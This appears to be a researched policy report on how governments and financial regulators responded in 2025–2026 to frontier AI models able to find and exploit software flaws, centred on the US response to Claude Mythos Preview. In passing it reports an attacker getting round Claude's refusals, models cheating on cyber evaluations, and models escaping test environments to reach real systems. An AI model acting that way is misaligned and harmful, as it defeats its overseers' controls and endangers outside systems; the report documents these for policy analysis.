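# Government responses to the cyber risk of frontier AI in 2025–2026: the United States, European Union, Australia and Japan

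## What changed in AI and hacking, and which authorities had to respond?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. In 2026 some became able to find software flaws and turn them into working attacks with little human help, and governments began to treat this as a risk to banks and other critical services. The American company Anthropic prompted most of the official activity on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so skilled at hacking that the company withheld it from general release. Security officials, financial regulators and central banks in the United States, the European Union, Australia and Japan responded within weeks, but they wrote few new rules. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a review for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, found that financial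 authorities were applying their existing cyber-risk frameworks with more urgency instead of building a separate regime for AI.

### From vulnerability to intrusion

Nearly all software contains mistakes. A mistake in the code or configuration that an attacker can use is called a vulnerability. It does no harm until someone writes an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability to break into a system or disrupt it. Writing exploits has traditionally been the hard part, because modern software has built-in defences. Operating systems shuffle the layout of their memory so that attackers cannot predict where anything is, and browsers run a web page's code in an isolated area called a sandbox. One vulnerability is often not enough to get past these defences, so attackers chain several together.

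A successful exploit usually gives the attacker a foothold on one machine. The attacker then steals passwords, moves to other machines, gains higher access rights and finally reaches the data or controls they were after. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mythos moment?* that this kind of work suits AI unusually well, because each step returns an error message, a log or a piece of code that immediately shows the model whether the step worked.

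A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. Ideally, whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, who publishes a patch that users install before anyone attacks. If an attacker finds the flaw before the maker knows about it, the flaw is a zero-day, and no patch exists. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program and use the differences to write an exploit that works on machines that have not been updated.

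Defenders long relied on that backwards work being slow. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Anthropic's researchers gave Mythos Preview flaws in the Firefox browser and the core of Microsoft Windows that had become public after the model's training data ended. The model produced working exploits in hours, a job that used to take weeks. The European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, describes the same shortening of time in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). Banks are especially exposed because they have to test a patch before installing it on systems that cannot go down.

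### What officials already knew in 2025

AI-assisted hacking predates Mythos Preview. In November 2025, five months before that model, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting a model write and run programs, against about thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. The model carried out most of the operation, and people stepped in mainly to approve important decisions. This account is based on Anthropic's own records.

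Crisanto and colleagues describe an Anthropic study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The account holders had used Claude at every stage of an attack, and the share of them that Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The study covers only people Anthropic caught, so it cannot show how common such use was.

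Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, a single attacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies and took more than 150 gigabytes of data, relying heavily on Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. As Crisanto and colleagues retell it, the attacker still directed the campaign and entered several agencies by manual methods. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker found ways round the refusals. Ordinary precautions such as patching and changing passwords could have closed many of the security gaps.

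By early 2026, AI had made attackers faster and lowered the skill they needed, but it was still mostly unable to write exploits for well-defended software.

### The announcement of Mythos Preview

Anthropic said that last barrier had fallen. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model had found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser, and had written exploits for them. The oldest flaw was 27 years old and was in OpenBSD, an operating system known chiefly for its security. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings in addition to the 27-year-old flaw.

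Carlini and colleagues compared how often two models could turn flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs programs embedded in web pages, into working exploits. Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found the flaws but succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a system overnight and had a complete exploit in the morning. Carlini and colleagues add that nobody had trained the model specifically for this, and that the ability emerged with general improvement in coding and reasoning. This is perhaps the most worrying detail in the post for regulators, because it implies that any company building a better programming model may also end up with a better hacking model.

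Outsiders could not check much of this at the time. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe them. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that it could later prove it had held them in April. Contractors hired by Anthropic also reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings in 89% of cases. Anthropic released the model only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing, to give them a head start.

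The same ability also helped defenders. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* reports that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixed 22 security bugs after scanning the browser with Opus 4.6, then found 271 vulnerabilities with Mythos.

### How others tested the claims

Within a week, officials had evidence independent of Anthropic's claims, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published its own results. AISI's simpler exercises are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden token. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

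Single tasks say little about a whole attack, so AISI also built two simulated networks, or cyber ranges. "The Last Ones" is a corporate network in which a full takeover needs 32 steps, about 20 hours of work for a human expert by AISI's estimate. "Cooling Tower" is a simulated power plant. Its seven steps are larger, and the attacker has to cross from ordinary office systems into the controls of the cooling equipment. In April Mythos Preview finished the corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts and failed at the power plant. A later version of the same model, which AISI tested in May, did better:

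| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 3 of 10 | not completed |

For comparison, the ESRB notes that models from the end of 2025 got through 34% of the corporate network on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares the results with a longer trend in the length of task, measured in human working time, that models complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both far exceeded that trend. The test could not measure by how much, because Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time.

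The ranges are easier to attack than real networks. They have no defenders or security software watching for intruders, the model is not penalised for setting off an alarm, and it starts with access to the network. AISI therefore confined its conclusion to "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" and declined to say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which makes any single score harder to interpret. The scores may also understate what the models can do, because AISI limited how much computing they could use and performance was still rising at the limit.

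*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. It uses 898 real flaws that software makers had already fixed: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. For each flaw, the model received the vulnerable code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It then had two hours to run unauthorized code and retrieve a secret that only such code could reach. A second AI system checked that the model had used the intended flaw.

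With standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times, GPT-5.5 120 times and Opus 4.6 15 times. When the successful attacks were repeated with those defences on, 45 of Mythos Preview's exploits and 21 of GPT-5.5's still worked.

Mythos Preview's 157 successes on the 898 flaws may understate or overstate its skill. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the 17% success rate understates its skill on the rest. Each model had one attempt, and when the researchers allowed six hours, Mythos Preview kept finding exploits well after the first two. It also reached the secret another 69 times through a different flaw from the one it had been given. However, the benchmark omits Windows and mobile phones, and it gives the model a known flaw that a real attacker would first have to find. Academics designed the tests, but Anthropic ran the trials of its own model, with extra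 instructions that the other models did not get. The ranking of the top two models therefore deserves less weight than their lead over all the older models.

A related test, ExploitBench, more closely resembles the race between attackers and defenders that follows a patch. It gives a model 41 flaws in the V8 JavaScript engine, together with the patch for each. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview achieved full control of the engine on 21 of them. Only one other model did this, on two occasions and with the help of purpose-built software.

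Sceptics doubted that any of this was an emergency. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarised their case in June: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, OpenAI released it to the public in April, and no catastrophe followed. The comparison is fair, but it omits the safeguards. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests without them. When they restored OpenAI's default filters, GPT-5.5 produced no exploits, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. The absence of a catastrophe after April is therefore weak evidence that the models were harmless, and somewhat better evidence that filters work against people who do not try hard to evade them. Crisanto and colleagues record a stronger reason for scepticism: an exploit is one part of an attack, and the attacker must still choose a target, keep access and avoid notice.

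The cost of an attack affects who might attempt one. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens, the units companies use to measure the text a model reads and writes. At July 2026 prices, that came to $5,000–$10,000 with Mythos Preview and as little as $50–$100 with the cheapest models. These prices are per attempt, and a cheap model may well fail where Mythos Preview succeeds. Still, falling prices can favour attackers even if both sides adopt the tools equally fast, because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every system all the time.

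### Where capability stands in late 2026

The spring results are already out of date, because Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has safeguards that block high-risk requests such as writing exploits. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos, which has relaxed safeguards.

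*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. Scores on published flaws need careful interpretation because some of the flaws may have been in the model's training data, a problem Carlini and colleagues had raised in April. Mozilla's experience is less open to this objection. Its engineers had spent the year removing bugs from Firefox with successive Claude models, each round leaving fewer and subtler ones, and Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures.

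It is uncertain how long only a few American companies will have this ability. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had narrowed from six to ten months in 2025. AISI warned against assuming that open-weight models would make the same jump as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models of that level to be widely available within six to twelve months, between November 2026 and May 2027.

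Incidents during testing have also shown that the skill models displayed on undefended ranges carries over to some real companies' systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test with their safeguards off used a zero-day to escape their test environment, then ran unauthorised code on the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests. These incidents show that an attack may now begin without a human attacker, but they do not show that a model can defeat a well-run bank.

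### Four kinds of authority

No government had a single office in charge of responding to the cyber risk of frontier AI. Four kinds of authority shared the work, and each could address only part of the problem.

Security agencies understand the threat best. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in the United States, ENISA in the EU, the Australian Signals Directorate, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office and similar agencies collect intelligence, publish advice and help victims. Some can give orders to government departments, but they rely largely on persuasion with private companies.

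Financial supervisors have stronger powers over a smaller group of organisations. Prudential supervisors, such as the European Central Bank (ECB), the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority and the US Federal Reserve, oversee the soundness of banks and insurers. They can inspect a bank, demand changes and, in serious cases, fine it or restrict its business. Their main concern here is operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep critical services running, or restore them, during a disruption. Banks rely on outside software and cloud services, which creates third-party risk. Many also use the same few suppliers and could fail together, which is concentration risk. A supervisor can usually press those suppliers only through the banks that buy from them.

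Central banks look after the financial system as a whole, including the payment networks through which banks settle with one another. They are therefore more concerned about a flaw in software that many banks use than about a break-in at one bank. The ECB and the Federal Reserve also supervise banks, whereas in Australia and Japan a separate agency is the main supervisor.

Of the four types of authority, only AI regulators are responsible for the models themselves. The EU's regulator is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces duties on developers of general-purpose models. The United States, Australia and Japan have institutes that test models and give advice but lack comparable powers over developers.

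The division leaves gaps. A bank supervisor can tell a bank to patch faster but cannot make the software maker write the patch. An AI regulator can question a developer about safeguards but has no say over a bank's old computers. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source code that everyone depends on, and hardly any authority can require them to do anything. Aldasoro and colleagues see an economic reason for governments to step in, because firms left alone will search too little for flaws in shared software. A firm that finds one bears the cost of the search, while every user benefits.

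### From a private meeting to a restriction on a model

The measures that authorities took in 2026 differ greatly in force, and press reports often don't distinguish them clearly. They appear below in order of what they legally oblige someone to do, from weakest to strongest.

| Instrument | What the recipient has to do | What happens if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Private meeting | Answer questions about its exposure | Usually closer attention from the authority |
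| Public warning | Nothing; the advice is there to take | No penalty |
| Supervisory expectation | Show supervisors that it meets a stated standard under existing rules | Criticism at inspection, then possible formal action |
| Demanded plan | Submit a plan of what it will fix and by when | Supervisors can hold it to its own dates |
| Binding rule | Comply with the law | Fines or other penalties |
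| Restriction on a model | Stop supplying the model to some or all users | Legal sanctions against the developer |

Central banks were questioning commercial banks about the new models within days of the April announcement, according to press reports that Aldasoro and colleagues cite. On 22 June, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a public warning that urged organisations to patch faster and expose fewer systems to attack. The main binding rule involved, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), predates Mythos and governs technology risk in financial firms.

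A measure's practical effect can differ from its legal force. An informal question from the supervisor that controls a bank's licence may change more within days than a statute does in a year. A supervisory expectation creates no new law, but a bank will find it hard to ignore when inspectors will return to ask about it.

The strongest measure was a US export-control directive that led Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its two newest models on 12 June 2026. The US government lifted the directive on 1 July. Banks and agencies in Europe, Australia and Japan that had been using the models for cyber defence lost access to them, and their own authorities had no part in the decision.

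## How did US financial officials respond to Claude Mythos?

US financial officials first raised the risk with banks in private, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell warned the heads of the country's largest banks on 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Federal supervisors then discussed the risk in speeches, testimony and reports for the rest of the year. New York's Department of Financial Services, a state regulator, gave firms the most detailed written advice.

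Several agencies supervise American finance. The Federal Reserve oversees the companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many of the remaining state banks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulate securities and derivatives markets. States also license banks and insurers.

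### The meeting of 7 April

Bessent and Powell held the meeting at the Treasury's headquarters in Washington. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) lists five chief executives among those they summoned: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important, meaning that global financial stability depends partly on the stability of these banks. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, which already had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, could not attend.

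The guest list comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. The banks and the Federal Reserve declined to comment, and the Treasury did not reply. But Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, confirmed the meeting itself on Fox News. According to a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), Hassett said the bankers were already in town for other meetings and that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury, along with Jay Powell". Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, also mentioned the meeting in a speech later that month.

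Neither Hassett nor Bowman described any demand on the banks. Hassett said Bessent "went through the cyber risks" to make sure the bankers knew about them, and the anonymous sources agreed that the meeting was meant to raise awareness and encourage precautions. The public evidence therefore supports calling the meeting a warning. Some of Bloomberg's sources also interpreted Powell's presence as a sign that officials saw a threat to the whole financial system.

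Hassett also said the administration's precautions included Anthropic "agreeing to hold back the public release" until officials had worked everything out. Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision. Both accounts could be true, since one of Reuters' sources said the company had briefed senior officials before the announcement, but Hassett's remark does not establish that the government asked for the delay.

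### The dispute between the government and Anthropic

When Bessent warned banks about Mythos, the Treasury had just stopped using Anthropic's products. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Fortune (2026) attributes the order to Anthropic's refusal to let users deploy Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with it, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

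Civilian agencies began to comply on Monday 2 March, when Bessent announced that the Treasury was ending all use of Claude (Salcedo, 2026, *Anthropic Loses All US Treasury Contracts, Bessent Says*). The State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services did the same (Daily Sabah, 2026, *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*), and Reuters (2026) reported that the federal housing finance regulator and the mortgage agencies did too. In the week of the bank meeting, a federal appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's label while Anthropic challenged it.

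Trump's order applied to government agencies, not banks, so banks could still buy from Anthropic, though Hegseth's bar could affect a bank that also worked for the Pentagon. The company and the government still talked about Mythos despite the dispute. Officials were treating Anthropic as an unacceptable supplier to the Treasury while taking its claims about cyber risk seriously enough to call in the heads of Wall Street's banks.

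### Bowman's speech and the reasons for flexibility

Bowman set out the Federal Reserve's thinking on 27 April at a roundtable of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings the main US financial regulators together. In the speech, published on 1 May as *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026) described Mythos as useful to banks looking for their own weaknesses but dangerous if attackers used it to find those weaknesses.

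She wanted supervisors to follow new developments, coordinate across government, talk regularly with banks and keep reviewing their own expectations with help from industry. She did not set banks a deadline for patching or ask them for a plan. She acknowledged that banks of every size were worried about getting access to Mythos, a problem that supervisors could not solve with guidance.

Bowman's main argument for flexibility was that banks differ greatly in size. By the OCC's count, 695 of the 961 banks it supervised in September 2025 had less than $1 billion in assets, and 54 had more than $10 billion. Bowman argued that small banks have fewer resources but still need new technology, so supervisors should let them adopt AI in ways that suit their business. This argument is about how banks use AI, and it is less clear how far it applies to defence, because a small bank often runs the same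 vulnerable software as a large one and an attacker can search both automatically.

Ten days before the speech, the Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC replaced their guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank loses money because a mathematical model it relies on is wrong. The new text excludes generative AI, which includes language models, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. Bowman said supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its purpose and that fast-changing technology might need different treatment. The change makes it easier for a bank to try a model such as Mythos on its own code. It also leaves the bank to decide, under more general rules, how to check its work and limit what the model can access.

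On 4 June Bowman (2026) told the House Financial Services Committee that frontier models had "dramatically accelerated" the discovery of vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, including banking. She promised to support government-wide work on cybersecurity and called for "agile" supervision. Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, said at the same hearing that his agency's job was to "facilitate, not stymie, responsible innovation" (Schroeder, 2026).

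Bowman also described a wider change in Federal Reserve supervision that affects how examiners get banks to fix weaknesses. They would normally issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to address. Federal Reserve staff had reviewed all outstanding findings and concluded that many concerned paperwork or procedure, or held small banks to the practices of the largest. Bowman wanted examiners to concentrate on material financial risks, the kind that could make a bank fail.

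Slow patching is hard to classify under that distinction. A bank with many uninstalled patches may look financially healthy until someone breaks in, so an examiner could record the backlog as a procedural fault or as a serious danger. A policy of fewer procedural findings could make examiners more hesitant to press a bank about weaknesses that have not yet harmed it, although Bowman did not propose dropping cyber findings and her remarks about Mythos suggest that she took the threat seriously.

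### What federal rules already required

The OCC issued its own public warning in its spring report on risks to banks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026) quotes the agency's view that AI "lowers the barrier to entry for threat actors" and speeds up the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. The OCC recommended timely patching and multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) interprets the same report as a sign that the federal bank regulators would soon address banks' own use of AI.

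These recommendations created no new duties, but American banks already had several. OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026), which Congress requires annually, describes interagency standards requiring every bank to run an information security programme that protects customer information against "any anticipated threats or hazards". After the April meeting, a large bank could hardly argue that it had not anticipated AI-assisted attacks. Banks must also report serious incidents to their regulator, and in recent years regulators have made them hold some capital against operational losses, including those from cyber attacks.

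The OCC can require a bank to correct its failings. Separate laws also let it directly examine certain services that outside companies provide to banks. The OCC had these powers before Mythos and did not need a new AI rule to use them.

In December 2025, before the Mythos announcement, the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold for its "heightened standards" from $50 billion to $700 billion. These standards set minimum requirements for how a large bank governs its risks and how its board oversees them. The existing standards let the OCC include smaller banks whose operations are unusually complex or risky, and the general security standards would still cover every bank. But the proposal would relax oversight of risk management at many sizeable banks just as officials were warning that attacks on them would become faster.

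On 16 July the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC issued a joint statement about the sensitive documents that examiners collect from banks. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives network diagrams and detailed penetration test results as examples. In a penetration test, a bank hires people to attack its systems and report how they got in, so the results would be very useful to a real attacker. The agencies will let a bank's management identify material that may need extra protection. They also promised to tell affected banks within 72 hours of discovering a significant breach of confidential supervisory information, unless the law prevents it (Federal Reserve, 2026). These protections matter because an agency that collects descriptions of many banks' weaknesses becomes a valuable target itself.

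Bowman said the SEC was working with the Treasury and Federal Reserve on an international report about sound uses of AI in finance. Bowman chairs the committee responsible for the report at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The report concerns how financial firms should adopt AI, not how they should withstand attacks by it.

### New York's guidance

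On 21 May, New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) published two letters to the firms it regulates, which include state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, insurers and licensed virtual-currency businesses. In one, it warns chief information security officers about frontier AI. In the other, it lists measures to consider in a "heightened cybersecurity threat environment". Greenberg Traurig's *NYDFS Issues Dual Guidance on Heightened Cybersecurity Threats, Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that the AI letter refers security officers to particular parts of that list.

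DFS defines a heightened environment as a period when cyber risks are "significantly elevated" and therefore highly likely to affect a firm's systems, private information or operations, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A war or the release of a frontier AI model could create such a period. The guidance applies when a firm becomes aware of the danger, so the firm must judge when to act on it.

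On frontier AI, DFS advises firms to reconsider how they rank known vulnerabilities, fix them faster, agree on repair duties with important suppliers, and have people review AI-written code before it goes into use. The broader letter covers measures such as closing unneeded network connections, dividing networks so that an intruder cannot move freely, and testing whether backups can restore critical systems in the time planned.

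DFS wrote that the guidance "does not establish new legal requirements". A firm would not break the law merely by declining one of the suggestions, some of which exceed the minimum controls in New York's cybersecurity regulation. But that regulation is binding and requires firms to assess their cyber risks. A firm that left frontier AI out of its next assessment might have to explain the omission to an examiner.

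The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects DFS to ask about the letters in examinations and enforcement cases, because the department has often followed guidance with targeted enforcement. Law firms sell compliance advice, so they have some interest in stressing the danger, but the prediction fits how DFS tied its advice to an existing duty. Among the instruments compared earlier, the letters are close to a supervisory expectation.

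Amendments to New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act also let DFS write and enforce rules on how large frontier AI developers govern their risks, an unusual power for a bank supervisor.

### Concern grew through November

For the spring edition of the Federal Reserve's financial stability report, New York Fed staff asked about 20 market contacts which risks stood out. Half mentioned AI, up from 30% the previous autumn, but geopolitical tension and an oil shock ranked higher, according to Insurance Business' *The Fed just doubled its AI risk warning* (2026).

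The next edition, published on 13 November, put AI first. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險* that 87% of respondents in September and October had named AI as a prominent risk to financial stability. Much of this concern was about high share prices and heavy borrowing to build data centres. The 43% who specifically named cyber attacks are a better measure of concern about hacking. In *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 樊 (2026) noted that respondents thought cyber attacks could have some of the most severe consequences of any risk, and that mentions of them had risen sharply since spring.

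Three days after the November report, Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr gave a speech on AI and financial stability, which he said was his fourth in a year devoted entirely to AI (Barr, 2026, *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*).

### Did US supervisors rely on persuasion?

US financial officials appear to have responded less formally than their counterparts elsewhere. In their survey of responses to Mythos, Crisanto and colleagues list only Bowman's speech and testimony for the United States, while their entries for the euro area, Australia, Hong Kong and Japan include letters, a circular or a formal request to firms. The White House also preferred cooperation. Executive Order 14409, signed in June, set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the repair of vulnerabilities and did not require developers to obtain a licence.

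The list makes the contrast look somewhat sharper than it was, because it leaves out the OCC's warning and mentions New York only in a footnote. It also can't include what examiners told individual banks, because supervisory findings are confidential. An American bank may have received a firm written demand. The available evidence shows only that federal supervisors' public response to this threat relied mainly on persuasion, backed by binding general rules.

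There is a reasonable case against sending banks more detailed guidance. In *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to patch faster, check their suppliers, restrict access and improve detection, but noted that none of this was new. If banks already know what good practice is, another letter may add paperwork without improving security much. Detailed instructions can also go out of date quickly when new models appear every few weeks.

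Two opinion articles in the trade newspaper American Banker criticized the decision to omit generative and agentic AI from the April guidance, objecting that it leaves too much to the banks. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* argues that attackers are adopting AI faster than traditional governance can adapt, and that banks remain responsible for the risk whatever regulators leave out. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) complains that bankers have to sort out the problems of AI agents by themselves. The complaint is strongest for small banks, which have fewer specialists to work out what a general duty means in practice.

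Differences in size are a weaker reason to avoid written guidance than Bowman's argument might suggest. Australia's securities regulator wrote to firms in May, telling them to act in proportion to their size and complexity. New York issued specific advice within about six weeks of the Mythos announcement, without creating a new rule or making every suggestion compulsory. Federal supervisors could have done something similar. It is harder to tell whether that would have made banks safer, because Crisanto and colleagues compare what authorities issued and do not measure how much faster banks fixed their systems afterwards.

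## What does the US executive order of June 2026 require, and what does it leave voluntary?

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for removing regulations that held back the American lead in AI, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The plan also proposed testing frontier models in partnership with their developers and creating a centre where operators of critical infrastructure could share warnings about AI threats. Executive Order 14306 on cybersecurity, issued a month earlier, had told defence, homeland security and intelligence officials to include flaws in AI software in their normal handling of vulnerabilities. That order addressed the risk of attackers breaking into AI systems. By spring 2026, the administration also had to deal with AI systems that could find flaws in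 other software.

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. An executive order is a presidential instruction that can bind federal agencies, but it can place duties on private companies only where an existing law gives the president that power. Order 14409 gives agencies tasks with deadlines and invites AI developers, software makers and banks to cooperate.

### What agencies have to do

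The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives most agencies 30 or 60 days to act:

| Who | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Committee on National Security Systems; the Pentagon | Prioritise the defence of military and other national security systems | 2 July |
| Department of Homeland Security, through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian federal systems, and help others obtain AI tools for defence | 2 July |
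| Treasury | Form a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities | 2 July |
| Office of Management and Budget | Look for existing grant money for developers of AI tools that detect vulnerabilities | 2 July |
| Office of Personnel Management | Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | 1 August |
| Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | Create a classified test of models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers | 1 August |
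| Attorney General | Prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | None |

CISA's directives are the most forceful part of the order. A binding operational directive (BOD) is a compulsory instruction to civilian federal agencies. Within days of the order, CISA issued BOD 26-04, which gives agencies as little as three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that CISA wants agencies to rank flaws by how easily attackers could exploit them and how much harm could follow. The directive doesn't apply to banks, although a bank or its examiner could use it as a benchmark. Agencies may also struggle to comply. *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster,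 2026) quotes a security executive who pointed out that agencies were already missing the deadlines for an older CISA list of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers are known to use.

The order also directs CISA to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get defensive tools, including the strongest models "where appropriate". This responds to the worry about access that Bowman had heard from banks of every size. But the order sets no target for how many of these institutions should get access, and CISA cannot make an AI company sell a model to a small bank. All of the order's tasks also depend on money that Congress has already approved.

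The order instructs the Attorney General to give priority to cases under existing laws against hacking, identity fraud and wire fraud, and this instruction creates no new crime. The priority cases include those where someone uses an AI agent to take data without permission.

### Secret tests and voluntary access

The order's most disputed section, on new AI models, requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA, which collects foreign intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The order itself sets no minimum score or amount of computing power for this category.

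The NSA can test a model that is already on sale, and designate it afterwards, without the company's consent. In that limited sense, companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported. But the order doesn't compel developers to hand over unreleased models, so testing before release depends on the voluntary framework.

A developer that takes part can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered. It can then give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the officials to choose those partners. The partners would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

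The 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, although news reports often call this a 30-day review before public release. The two dates can be very different. Through Project Glasswing, for example, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders with no general release. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave the government access for a week would still be acting within the order.

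Officials must protect the models they receive. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property, insider risk and nondisclosure. A developer would want all these protections before sharing an unreleased model, because a thief could use a stolen copy without the developer's safeguards.

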